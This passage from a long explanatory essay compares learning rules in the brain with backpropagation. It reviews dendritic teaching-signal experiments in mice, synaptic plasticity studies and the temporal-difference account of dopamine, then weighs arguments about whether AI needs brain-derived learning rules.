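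Suppose neurons A and B originally moved the cursor equally, and the experimenters change the formula so that A has five times as much effect as B. An animal that learns from a detailed error signal needs an internal estimate of each neuron's effect. If it still uses the old estimate, it will change A and B equally. An animal that learns by trial and error needs no estimate, and on average it will change A five times as much as B. Cursor control improves in both cases, so behaviour alone might not reveal the rule, but the changes in activity would.

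Portes and colleagues simulated this with recurrent networks, whose neurons also send signals to one another. They compared how activity changed from moment to moment before and after learning, and could tell which rule had trained a network from only measurements that an experimenter could plausibly make. Their test assumes that error-based learning relies on an imperfect estimate and that reinforcement learning doesn't. The changes expected under reinforcement learning also depend on which neurons fluctuate together, so an experimenter would have to measure those fluctuations.

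Such shared fluctuations are a serious complication in real brains. *How learning unfolds in the brain* (Hennig, Oby and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which monkeys moved a cursor using about 90 neurons in motor cortex. Within a day, the monkeys improved more on new formulas for converting activity into cursor movement if the formulas suited the existing patterns of shared activity. Those patterns changed very little, even when they limited performance. Activity also changed greatly in ways unrelated to the task. The learning rule may therefore be only part of the reason when activity moves in a direction that the gradient doesn't predict.

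### Neurons with known roles

*Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* describes mice that learned to move a reward port using the activity of a single motor cortex neuron chosen by the experimenters. Across 78 sessions in ten mice, performance improved within the first 40 trials, which typically took about seven minutes. The mouse brain can evidently identify which cell matters. But a reward signal broadcast to all neurons, as in REINFORCE, could also achieve this, so the result does not show that each neuron receives its own teaching signal.

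Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for such signals directly in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. A preprint reported results from six mice, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026. In each mouse, the team selected eight or ten layer 5 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. The apical dendrites of these neurons reach the surface of the cortex.

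The team randomly divided the selected neurons into two equal groups, P+ and P−. The difference between the groups' average activity rotated a striped pattern on a screen. P+ activity turned it towards a target angle and P− activity turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received sugar water. The difficulty was set so that untrained activity would succeed about half the time. The mice succeeded on 63 per cent of trials in the first eight days and 80 per cent in the next six, mainly by reducing P− activity while P+ activity stayed about the same.

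In ordinary learning, nobody knows whether a particular neuron should become more or less active, or therefore what its correct teaching signal would be. In an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Valerio Francioni gives the example of someone learning the piano. Recordings would show that brain activity changes as the person improves, but not which neurons to turn up or down to make the person play better. In the mouse task, the experimenters knew which neurons should become more or less active because they had assigned those roles themselves. They did so at random, so the two groups should not have differed systematically in location or function before training.

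When performance improved, the dendrites of the two groups should respond in the same way if a single number reached every cell, but in opposite ways if each neuron received a signal suited to its role.

### Separating dendrites from cell bodies

To test this, the team needed to separate the signal in the dendrite from the neuron's own firing. They recorded calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, at two points on the apical dendrite. They used the lower point, close to the cell body, to measure the cell's output. The upper point was just below the branches that receive feedback. Nearly every event appeared at both points, but the relative sizes of the two signals varied widely.

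For each neuron, the team plotted the size of the upper event against the size of the lower one and drew the best-fitting straight line. An event's residual is its distance above or below this line. For example, if the line predicts an upper event of 8 when the lower one is 10, an actual upper event of 9 has a residual of +1, meaning the dendrite has amplified it, and one of 7 has a residual of −1, meaning the dendrite has weakened it. Subtracting the line's prediction removes the part of the upper event that cell-body activity predicts, so the residual is a rough measure of extra input to the dendrite.

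Two checks supported this interpretation. Anaesthesia, which reduces feedback to the upper dendrites, lowered the residuals, and so did activating a type of layer 1 inhibitory cell that acts on these dendrites. The residuals also contained information about the task. A classifier could use them to tell rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63 per cent accuracy in the two seconds after the outcome and 57 per cent in the two seconds before it, compared with about 50 per cent for shuffled data in both periods.

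The most important result is that the average residuals of P+ and P− neurons had opposite signs, which reversed when the pattern turned away from the target. A single broadcast signal would not produce this reversal. While the pattern was turning towards the target, the average residual was 0.005 standard deviations in P+ neurons and −0.14 in P− neurons. While it was turning away, the averages were −0.10 and 0.05. The dendrites of P+ neurons were therefore relatively amplified when the error was falling, and those of P− neurons when it was rising.

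These differences are small, about 0.15 standard deviations, and the p-values probably make them look more certain than they are. The tests count hundreds of neurons in each group, but six mice with at most five neurons per group in each mouse can provide no more than 30, so the same cells must have been counted on many different days. The more persuasive evidence is that all six mice showed the pattern. It also remained when the team looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions.

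In another set of mice, the team activated the inhibitory cells in layer 1 throughout training using optogenetics, which controls genetically modified cells with light. These mice showed no difference between P+ and P− dendrites and did not learn the task. They succeeded on 51 per cent of trials early in training and 56 per cent late in training, neither reliably above chance.

Francioni and colleagues conclude that the dendritic signals are necessary for learning. That is plausible, but as well as removing a teaching signal, the manipulation cut the rate of calcium events near the cell bodies by almost 80 per cent in their measurements. The team reset the target to suit activity with the light on, so success was still possible, but neurons that fire much less may also learn less for other reasons. A more selective test would remove the difference between P+ and P− signals while leaving overall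 activity unchanged.

### What the dendritic signals leave open

The experiment is the best evidence so far that cortical neurons receive teaching signals suited to their individual roles. Mark Harnett, who led the work, calls it the first biological evidence of such learning in the cortex. The result is evidence against theories in which a broadcast reward is the only teaching signal, but it does not show that the cortex uses backpropagation.

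One difference from standard backpropagation is that the residuals followed the change in the error, not its size. Suppose the target is 90 degrees and the pattern turns from 30 to 60. The error falls from 60 to 30 degrees, but P+ neurons should still become more active. In backpropagation, their teaching signal would keep the same sign and shrink as the error shrank. It would not depend on whether the pattern was approaching the target or moving away.

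Francioni and colleagues suggest that difference target propagation might also explain the results, because the dendrites seem to contain information about both the error and what the cell body should do. They don't know whether the signals come from higher cortical areas, from chemicals such as dopamine, or from local circuits. They also didn't test whether errors pass from layer to layer, as they do in backpropagation.

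Alternatively, the dendritic signals might help to control current behaviour without guiding changes in synapses. The experimenters built the task so that any input that excites a P+ neuron tends to turn the pattern towards the target. Extra dendritic input to P+ neurons could therefore accompany falling error even if it had no role in learning. Comparing neurons with equal cell-body activity weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, and Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the question is open. The experiment measured changes in activity over days but didn't measure changes in particular synapses.

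Neurons outside the P+ and P− groups also make the results harder to interpret. Their activity had no direct effect on the screen, but if it was correlated with the activity of one group, their dendrites showed that group's pattern. These neurons may have influenced the P+ and P− neurons indirectly, in which case a good teaching signal should reach them too. Alternatively, the signal may only reflect which neurons tend to be active together.

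If these are teaching signals, they are some evidence against fixed random feedback in this part of the brain. Feedback alignment needs forward weights that can adapt to the feedback, but the experimenters fixed the final forward step, which was the formula that turned activity into rotation. They also assigned the neurons to the two groups at random, so fixed feedback should have sent both groups similar signals on average. To send them signals of opposite sign, the brain would have had to adjust the feedback to each neuron's role or work out that role in some other way.

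### Synapses that respond to a change in activity

The dendritic recordings compare two parts of a neuron at nearly the same moment. Under the NGRAD hypothesis, the teaching signal can instead be a change in the neuron's activity over time. In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) used slices of mouse hippocampus to test what this predicts for individual synapses.

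In the theory behind the experiment, a network first predicts what will happen and then receives the actual outcome. The outcome changes activity throughout the network, and each synapse follows the equilibrium propagation rule, apart from its scale:

ΔW = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻,

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is that of the receiving neuron, and the signs mark the outcome (+) and the prediction (−). Jang and colleagues propose that loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, produce one such cycle about every 200 milliseconds.

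They imitated the cycle with electrodes. For the first 100 milliseconds, they stimulated the incoming fibres at either 25 or 50 pulses a second and injected a correspondingly low or high current into the receiving neuron. For the next 100 milliseconds, they either kept both at the same level or switched both to the other level. After ten repetitions, they tracked how strongly the neuron responded to a test pulse.

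If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2, the contrast rule predicts a change of 4 − 1 = 3 when activity rises and 1 − 4 = −3 when it falls. A simple Hebbian rule adds the two products instead of subtracting one from the other, so it predicts the same increase whether activity rises or falls, and the largest increase when activity stays high.

| Activity in the two halves | Contrast rule | Simple Hebbian rule | Measured response (before = 1) |
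|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 3 | 5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| High, then low | −3 | 5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Low throughout | 0 | 2 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| High throughout | 0 | 8 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The comparison between rising and falling activity is the most convincing part. Both conditions contained the same total stimulation, but synapses strengthened in one and weakened in the other. The evidence that constant activity has no effect is weaker, because with only 11 or 12 cells in each of these conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate strengthening. The difference between rising activity and constant high activity was 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.17.

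Jang and colleagues tested whether a synapse could use a change in activity that the electrodes supplied. They did not test whether a living brain produces changes that represent errors, and they studied the hippocampus rather than the neocortex. They therefore overstate the results when they regard them as critical support for the hypothesis that the neocortex learns by backpropagation.

The experiment also changed the activity of the sending and receiving neurons together. Many versions of the NGRAD hypothesis need only the receiving neuron's activity to change, so distinguishing them from the contrast rule would require a test with steady input. Jang and colleagues suggest a simple chemical explanation, in which the process that strengthens a synapse responds faster than the one that weakens it. A synapse could have this property whether or not the brain used it to correct errors. Even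 so, the results are a success for the theory, which predicted opposite changes from the same total activity and could easily have been wrong.

### Dedicated error neurons

Alternatively, some neurons may specialise in representing errors. Experiments in several species have found cells that respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal expected, and many of these candidate error neurons are in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. In the circuit model of Max and colleagues, neurons in these layers calculate errors, while layer 5 neurons represent the current input or prediction. Each layer 5 neuron receives representations from other areas in one compartment and errors from nearby cells in another.

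The voltage of the cell body, u, settles at a weighted average of the two compartments. If we ignore the leakage of current, it is

u = (g_rep × u_pred + g_err × u_err) / (g_rep + g_err),

where u_pred and u_err are the voltages of the compartments and the two g values measure how strongly each is connected to the cell body. Suppose u_pred is 10 and u_err is 14. If the first connection is nine times as strong as the second, the cell body settles at 10.4, so the error barely alters the neuron's activity. If the connections are equally strong, it settles at 12. The synapses learn from voltage differences of this kind, and they can do so continuously, without separate phases for activity and learning.

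A rival family of models needs no error neurons. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* describes one such circuit, in which neurons receive sensory input through their lower dendrites and feedback through their apical dendrites. Local inhibitory cells learn to copy the activity of the layer above. If the copy is accurate, inhibition cancels the feedback. If a teaching signal then reduces activity in the layer above from 5 to 4 while the copy stays at 5, a difference of −1 remains in the apical dendrite and acts as the error.

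Max and colleagues object that these inhibitory cells would have to copy other neurons exactly, which is unlikely because they receive input from many different cells. In their simulations, models that construct errors in dendrites failed to scale beyond two cortical areas, whereas theirs learned across many. This result is a reason to prefer error neurons if the cortex learns across many areas in this way. But it doesn't show that cells that respond to surprises teach other neurons, since they might instead direct attention or alert the animal.

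The dendritic recordings in mice do not show which of the two models is right. Francioni and colleagues measured a signal in layer 5 dendrites that could have been calculated there or could have arrived from error neurons. Max and colleagues point out that the recordings fit one version of their circuit, in which representations and errors both reach the apical dendrites. To distinguish the models, an experimenter would have to record neurons in layers 2 and 3 during the same task, then silence those whose activity tracks the error. This should remove the teaching signal from layer 5 if the error-neuron model is right, but the signal should be able to persist if the dendrites calculate errors themselves.

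### Different rules within one brain

The brain probably uses more than one learning rule, which makes all these tests harder to interpret. In 2025, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported in *Science* that synapses on the same neuron can follow different rules. They tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. On the lower dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired. On the apical dendrites, they tended to strengthen if they were active together with neighbouring synapses. Blocking the neuron's firing reduced strengthening on the lower dendrites but not on the apical ones.

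This is a problem for any model that applies one formula to every synapse. It fits better with models that give the two sets of dendrites different functions, although it does not confirm the specific functions they propose. Strengthening through activity in neighbouring synapses is not obviously a response to an error.

Some synapses also change after a single experience. In the hippocampus, a long burst of electrical activity in a neuron's dendrites can make the neuron start responding to a place that the animal has passed through only once or a few times. Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues showed in 2017 that this process, called behavioural timescale plasticity, can strengthen inputs that were active seconds before or after the burst. Ordinary spike-timing-dependent plasticity, by contrast, works over tens of milliseconds and usually needs many repetitions.

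The burst works like a teaching signal for one neuron, determining which recent inputs are strengthened, but it may mark a place as worth remembering rather than represent an error. The neurons are in CA1, the same region of the hippocampus that Jang and colleagues studied. The same type of cell seems able to learn from changes within a fifth of a second and from events several seconds apart, depending on how experimenters stimulate it. A result from one protocol is therefore weak evidence against a different rule, even in the same cells.

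Hennig and colleagues argue that several learning processes can operate even during simple tasks. Experimenters may therefore make more progress by asking which signals change particular synapses during a particular task than by looking for one rule for the whole brain.

### What the main hypotheses predict

The leading proposals make different predictions about where and when a teaching signal should appear. More than one could be true, since a target or an activity difference could also involve the apical dendrites.

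| Hypothesis | Apical dendrites | Error neurons | Timing of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast reward | No signal suited to each neuron's role | Not needed | Reward may arrive later, and eligibility traces bridge the gap |
| Errors calculated in dendrites | Signed mismatch between feedback and local inhibition | Not needed, but inhibitory cells must copy the layer above | Errors present during normal activity |
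| Dedicated error neurons | May receive errors from nearby cells, depending on the neuron's shape | Needed, probably in layers 2 and 3 | Activity and learning continue together |
| Difference target propagation | May carry a desired level of activity | Not needed | Usually separate phases for the output and the target |
| Activity differences over time | No separate error signal needed | Not needed | Prediction first, then outcome, with synapses following the change |
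| Fully settled predictive coding | May represent prediction errors | Needed unless dendrites represent the errors | Activity shifts substantially before synapses change |

Behavioural tests can help with the last row, as they did for prospective configuration, but different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Variations on the mouse experiment could be more decisive. If the experimenters froze the pattern some distance from its target, a dendritic signal that represented the error should continue, while one that represented the change in error should fade.

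Experimenters could also swap the roles of the P+ and P− neurons after training. If feedback is fixed, the dendritic signals would keep their old signs, at least at first. If the brain can adjust its feedback, the signs should reverse as the mouse learns the new arrangement. If performance recovered well before the signs reversed, the dendritic signals could not have caused the relearning.

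## Whether either field needs the other's learning rules

Several of the hypotheses that these experiments could distinguish, such as difference target propagation, began as ways to train machines. But training machines well doesn't make an algorithm an accurate description of the brain, and even a perfect description would not necessarily improve any machine. Temporal-difference learning is the best case for studying what neuroscience gains from computing, because neuroscientists have been checking it against neural recordings since the 1990s.

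### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The psychologist Leon Kamin discovered this effect, called blocking, in the 1960s. It suggests that animals learn when an outcome surprises them, and here the light already predicts the food. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into an equation in which learning is proportional to the difference between the outcome and the prediction. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount how Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this approach in the 1980s from whole trials to successive moments. The result was temporal-difference (TD) learning, which engineers have used to train programs that play backgammon and chess at master level.

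TD learning estimates a value V for each moment, which is the total reward still to come, with distant rewards counting for less. The error at time t is the reward plus the discounted next prediction minus the current prediction:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t),

where r is the reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount. The learner then changes V(t) by a fraction of this error.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the error with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The monkeys learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a small light came on. If the juice counts as a reward of 1 and no more reward follows, so the next prediction is 0, there are three cases.

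| At the time of the reward | TD error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected reward | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Short burst of firing |
| Expected reward | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| Expected reward omitted | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Firing falls below its resting rate |

The third case is the most persuasive because the neurons go quiet just when the juice should have arrived, even though nothing happens outside the animal at that moment. A cell that merely responded to pleasant events would not do this. Dopamine neurons fire steadily at rest, so they can signal a negative error by slowing down.

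After training, the neurons responded to the light instead of the juice, and the equation explains this too. The monkey can't predict when the light will come on, so V is 0 just before it and 1 just after. With no discounting, the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

The response takes several trials to move from the juice to the light. Suppose one moment of waiting separates the light from the juice, all values start at 0, and each error changes a value by half the error's size. On the first trial, the only error is at the juice. It equals 1 and raises the value of waiting to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at the juice is 0.5, and there is also an error of 0.5 when the light gives way to waiting, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. On the third trial, the error at the juice is 0.25, and the light now produces an error of 0.25 when it appears.

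Later experiments tested whether the dopamine signal causes learning. If it does, stimulating dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrives should undo blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment by Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues in which rats given this stimulation learned about a cue that blocking would normally have made them ignore.

Even if the theory is right, it describes only part of a learning rule. TD learning assigns credit to moments in time, but its error is a single number, so it doesn't specify how synapses in many layers should change. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged a related limit in 1997, noting that an animal that learned only from a broadcast number might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Engineers who combine TD learning with deep networks usually use backpropagation to turn the error into weight changes.

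### The challenge from causal learning

The strongest recent challenge, *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), proposes that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. If a cue precedes every reward but is followed by one only a tenth of the time, it is a poor predictor of reward but a good candidate for its cause. In the paper's model, ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event is worth finding a cause for.

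They ran eleven tests on mice, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for TD errors is strongest. In one test, mice new to the experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. TD learning predicts that the dopamine response to each drop will shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but the response grew. In another test, they suppressed dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward. Standard TD learning predicts that this will prevent the mice from learning, but all of them learned.

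Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every version of TD learning. The algorithm needs a list of the situations, called states, to which the animal assigns values, and a theorist can choose many different lists. They argue that this freedom currently makes the general theory unfalsifiable.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied with an experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice learned that an odour led to water 75 per cent of the time. One group then received extra water without warning, while another received the same amount after a different odour. The unannounced water reduced licking and the dopamine response to the first odour. The announced water left licking unchanged and reduced the dopamine response much less.

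TD learning can explain the difference if waiting between trials has its own value. If the odour is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth nothing, the odour produces an error of 0.75. If unannounced water makes waiting worth 0.3, the error falls to 0.45. Announced water adds less to the value of waiting, because the mouse knows that no water will come until it smells something. ANCCR compares events with their average rates, which were similar in the two groups, so it predicted similar responses. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none fitted the data.

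Some of their own TD models failed too, including one with no states between trials, which could support the complaint about flexibility. But recurrent networks that they trained to predict reward from the cues and rewards alone developed states like those in the most successful hand-built model, which is a fairly good answer to the complaint. A *Nature Neuroscience* commentary, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that the results reaffirm the TD account.

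Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice with gaps of either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice with the short gap needed about 94 pairings of cue and reward to learn, and mice with the long gap needed about 9, so both groups took roughly the same total time. ANCCR predicts this because the size of its updates at each reward depends on the time between rewards. In standard TD learning, the learning rate is a free parameter, so a theorist could make it depend on the gap between rewards, but the theory doesn't require this.

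In January, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) reported another success for the backward-looking model in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. Mice learned that two tones could each lead to sugar, then stopped responding to the first tone after it went unrewarded. Mice normally relearn such a tone within a few trials, but they relearned it slowly if they had since spent several days receiving sugar only after the second tone. Those rewards seemed to have erased the memory of the first tone, which days of unrewarded tones had left intact. Recurrent networks of the kind Qian and colleagues used failed to reproduce a closely related result.

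Each side therefore has data that the other has not explained. A third possibility is that dopamine signals prediction errors about more than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, before those cues had any connection with reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the TD framework significantly or to abandon it. The simplest version of TD is probably wrong as a complete account of dopamine. But any rival theory has to reproduce the pattern in the table above, which is among the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

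TD learning has been an explanatory success by the standards of neuroscience, although a partial one. It explained why dopamine neurons should stop responding to juice and start responding to a light that predicts it, and it predicted the results of later experiments. This work didn't make backgammon programs play better, but it didn't need to in order to succeed as neuroscience. Engineers already had the algorithm, and their success with it showed that a system could learn difficult tasks from prediction errors. That was a reason to look for these errors in the brain, but only recordings could show whether they were there.

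### The case for borrowing from brains

Ideas have also moved from neuroscience to AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) begins with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose 1943 description of the neuron as a simple logical device laid the foundation for artificial neural networks. Convolutional networks took their layered design from the visual system. These ideas concern what a neuron computes and how neurons connect. TD learning came from studies of animal behaviour, not from measurements of synapses. Engineers have not yet adopted a rule from neuroscience for coordinating changes across many layers, and neuroscientists have not yet established one.

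In 2023, Anthony Zador and more than twenty other neuroscientists and AI researchers argued that AI still has much to learn from brains, an approach they call NeuroAI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to behave like a real one in its surroundings. Animals adapt to new situations with little experience, keep learning throughout life, and use little energy. Large language models, by contrast, train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

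*The brain as a blueprint* makes a similar case and suggests some mechanisms. In the cortex, one type of inhibitory cell acts on the dendrites of excitatory neurons and can prevent their synapses from changing. A second type inhibits the first when attention or a reward makes an event important, which lets the synapses change. The cortex could therefore combine a broadcast signal that controls when to learn with local signals that control what to learn. Current AI systems rarely combine the two. A network that changed only when something mattered might overwrite less of its earlier knowledge, but this hypothesis still needs testing in machines.

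The survey acknowledges many failed attempts to apply neuroscience to AI, and suggests that such failures often reflect gaps in our understanding of the brain. This may be true, but the same explanation could be given for any failure, so it is weak support for trying again. Some biological features may also be of no use to a machine. For example, networks that obey Dale's law can train as efficiently as ordinary ones under suitable conditions, but this doesn't show that the constraint is useful.

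The brain's advantages may not come from its learning rule, either. An animal inherits useful circuits from evolution, chooses what to explore, and receives information through several senses at once. Any of these could reduce the number of examples it needs. Language models can also learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt without changing any weights, although this learning lasts only while the examples remain available. The case for the brain's rule is strongest for continual learning, which requires changing connections without losing what they already store.

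### Hinton's comparison of digital and biological learning

Hinton spent decades looking for a learning procedure that the brain could use, but in 2023 he began to argue publicly that digital systems might learn better than brains. His talk abstract, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, gives two main reasons. The first is that digital copies of a model can share what they learn. Thousands of copies can each train on different data and then average their weight changes. If one copy of the two-weight chain computes a decrease of 0.2 for w1 and another computes a decrease of 0.1, both can lower w1 by 0.15 and benefit from both examples.

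People can't do this, because no synapse in one brain has an exact counterpart in another. They have to teach one another through words and demonstrations, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Devices that use mortal computation have the same drawback. The second reason is that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. Hinton concludes that large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, while brains have the advantage of using little power.

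The first argument is strong, but it supports digital hardware rather than backpropagation, because copies of a network could also average the weight changes from predictive coding or feedback alignment. The advantage is also in the total amount of experience, so brains could still learn more from each example. The second argument relies on comparing backpropagation with procedures that people have found, which leaves out any better procedure the brain may have that is still undiscovered.

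Brains and language models may also need different rules because they face different problems. Hinton's earlier estimates imply that a person has about 100,000 synapses for every second of life. Engineers usually train language models on many more words than the models have weights. A rule that suits a learner with many connections relative to its experience might not suit one with few, which would limit what either field could borrow from the other.

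### Whether AI needs the brain's rule

Beren Millidge, whose criticism of the equivalence between predictive coding and backpropagation appears above, once thought that understanding how the brain assigns credit would be necessary, or at least very useful, for building AI with abilities as broad as a person's, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). By 2023, Millidge thought that larger models, simple objectives and backpropagation would probably be enough, without new insight from neuroscience. Millidge also expected AGI to arrive before competitive neuromorphic hardware.

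The forecast has held up well so far, as AI has become far more capable since 2023 without a learning rule from the brain. Companies don't publish every detail of how they train the leading models of 2026, but the general method is well known. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers and completed tasks. Backpropagation computes the gradient in both stages, and the survey by Al Mubasher and Awad found no replacement for it in the largest systems.

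The reinforcement-learning stage does draw partly on animal research. As Qian and colleagues point out, one common family of methods scores an action by how much better it turned out than expected, which the TD error approximates. But this idea goes back to Rescorla and Wagner, and Millidge's forecast was about new insights.

AI's progress since 2023 is strong evidence that the field can advance without the brain's learning rule, but much weaker evidence that the rule would not help. Millidge did not claim that it wouldn't help, and he expected algorithms like predictive coding to eventually be the future of AI on neuromorphic hardware, because that hardware could use less energy than GPUs.

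Existing alternatives to backpropagation have performed poorly on GPUs, but the brain's actual rule might still succeed in a machine, because feedback alignment and predictive coding are only guesses about that rule and may be wrong. The brain's abilities don't prove that its rule would help engineers, since the rule may depend on the rest of the brain. Until neuroscientists identify it, engineers can test only particular proposals. A useful test would give a proposed rule and backpropagation the same stream of changing tasks and the same amount of energy, and would let backpropagation use the standard remedies for forgetting, such as retraining on old examples.
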